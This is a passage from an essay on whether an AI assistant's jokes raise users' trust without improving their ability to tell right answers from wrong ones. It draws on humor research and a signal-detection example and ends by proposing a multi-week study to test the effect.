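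The doubt may be part of why the candidate seemed more competent. When Bitterly and Schweitzer accounted for whether people believed the admission, the pun's effect on perceived competence almost disappeared in the seasoning experiment and fell by about half in the other. This kind of analysis can't prove causation, but it makes sense that people would see a cook as more competent if they don't believe the cook's admission.

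For an assistant, this could make an honest warning misleading. Suppose it tells a user, "I often get dates wrong, which may be why I'm still single." If people respond as they did to the candidate, the user will find the assistant more competent and take the warning less seriously. The experiments involved human candidates, and people might take an assistant's warnings more literally. Even so, the result suggests that putting the true answer beside a joke may not make the joke safe. The answer prevents one misunderstanding, but the user may doubt it because of the joke.

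Jokes also affect how much people respect the person telling them. *Risky Business* (Bitterly, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2017) reports eight experiments on humor and status, mostly set in workplaces. A successful joke made the teller seem more confident and more competent, which raised their status. An inappropriate joke also made the teller seem confident, but less competent, and could lower their status. An assistant that jokes easily may therefore seem confident whether or not it has good grounds for its answer.

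In people, wit is some evidence of ability. Bitterly and colleagues cite studies that found correlations between humor and intelligence, so a listener has some reason to be impressed by a good joke. But developers can train a model for humor separately, as Ajayi and Mitra did with HumorGen, without teaching it anything about contracts. A witty remark about the filename therefore gives the user very little evidence about whether the contract renews.

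### More trust, but no better judgment

Humor could make users feel more trust in an assistant without making them better at judging its answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. With the plain version, a user accepts 60 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, and rejects or checks the rest. With the funny version, which gives the same answers, the user accepts 70 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones.

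| | Plain version | Funny version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 48 of 80 (60%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All answers accepted | 54 | 64 |
| Difference between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points |
| Felt trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The user relies on the funny version more and reports more trust in it, but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists often measure that ability with a quantity called *d*′:

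*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. *d*′ is about 0.78 for both the plain version, 0.25 − (−0.52), and the funny version, 0.52 − (−0.25). The jokes have made the user more willing to say yes to any answer.

In this case the extra willingness might even help. The user accepts eight more right answers and only two more wrong ones, and was arguably too suspicious to begin with. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *B* the benefit of accepting a right answer and *C* the cost of accepting a wrong one. Accepting more of both at the same rate helps only if

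*a* × *B* > (1 − *a*) × *C*

If 80 percent of the answers are right, the user benefits from accepting them as long as a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true of advice about filenames, but a wrong answer that leaves the user with an unwanted year of a contract could easily do more harm than that. If the assistant were right only half the time, the same jokes would lead the user to accept as many wrong answers as right ones. A user with warranted trust would accept fewer answers from the less accurate assistant, but the user can't tell from the jokes how accurate the assistant is.

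The effect would matter most for answers that nobody checks. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people in German-speaking countries, participants often verified answers that mattered to their work or personal lives but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. They also learned from experience when to be careful. Users may eventually become more cautious if an assistant makes errors, but only if they find out about them.

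Some people notice when an assistant's manner is better than its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how a chatbot's warmth affects whether people check what it tells them. Of 199 participants who commented afterward, 19 said they trusted chatbots by default and 31 said they distrusted them. Only seven mentioned warmth, and four of those were critical, including one who found the chatbot often incorrect "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". But a friendly manner could influence people who never mention it, so we can't tell from these comments how large the effect is.

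### A decisive study

To learn whether humor affects warranted trust, researchers would have to record separately how people respond to right answers and to wrong ones. Participants could use an assistant for four weeks, asking it five questions a day from a list with known answers. One version would joke and another would be plain, but both would give the same facts and make the same mistakes. For each answer, the researchers would record whether the participant accepted, checked or rejected it. Training an assistant to be warm can cause problems of its own, so a third version, as friendly as the joking one but without jokes, would help separate the effects of humor from those of warmth.

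The study would need to be fairly large, because a useful assistant isn't often wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, each person sees 14 wrong answers in four weeks. With 300 people per version, each version gives 4,200 wrong answers. If people accept about 40 percent of them, and each person's decisions correlate with each other at 0.2, the difference in acceptance rates between two versions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The study could then detect a 5-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers, but probably not a 2-point rise.

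The study should also last for weeks, because people's first impressions of a joking assistant may change. Some of Sigma's teachers were tired of the jokes within an hour, and language models tend to repeat theirs. Participants should fill in a trust questionnaire every week to show whether felt trust changes with the assistant's accuracy or with its jokes. The assistant should sometimes admit that it is unsure, with a joke for some participants and without one for others, to test whether Bitterly and Schweitzer's result applies to machines.

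Correcting each mistake immediately protects participants but teaches them to be careful faster than they would learn in ordinary use. A reasonable compromise would be to use harmless questions and correct the mistakes at the end of each week, though people may behave differently when a mistake has consequences for them.

The results could favor humor. The students who found the comedy monologues funnier also read them more closely, and users who read an assistant's answers more closely might catch more of its errors. If so, users of the joking version would accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and *d*′ would rise. If they accepted more of both and *d*′ stayed the same, the jokes would have increased their trust without giving them a better reason for it.
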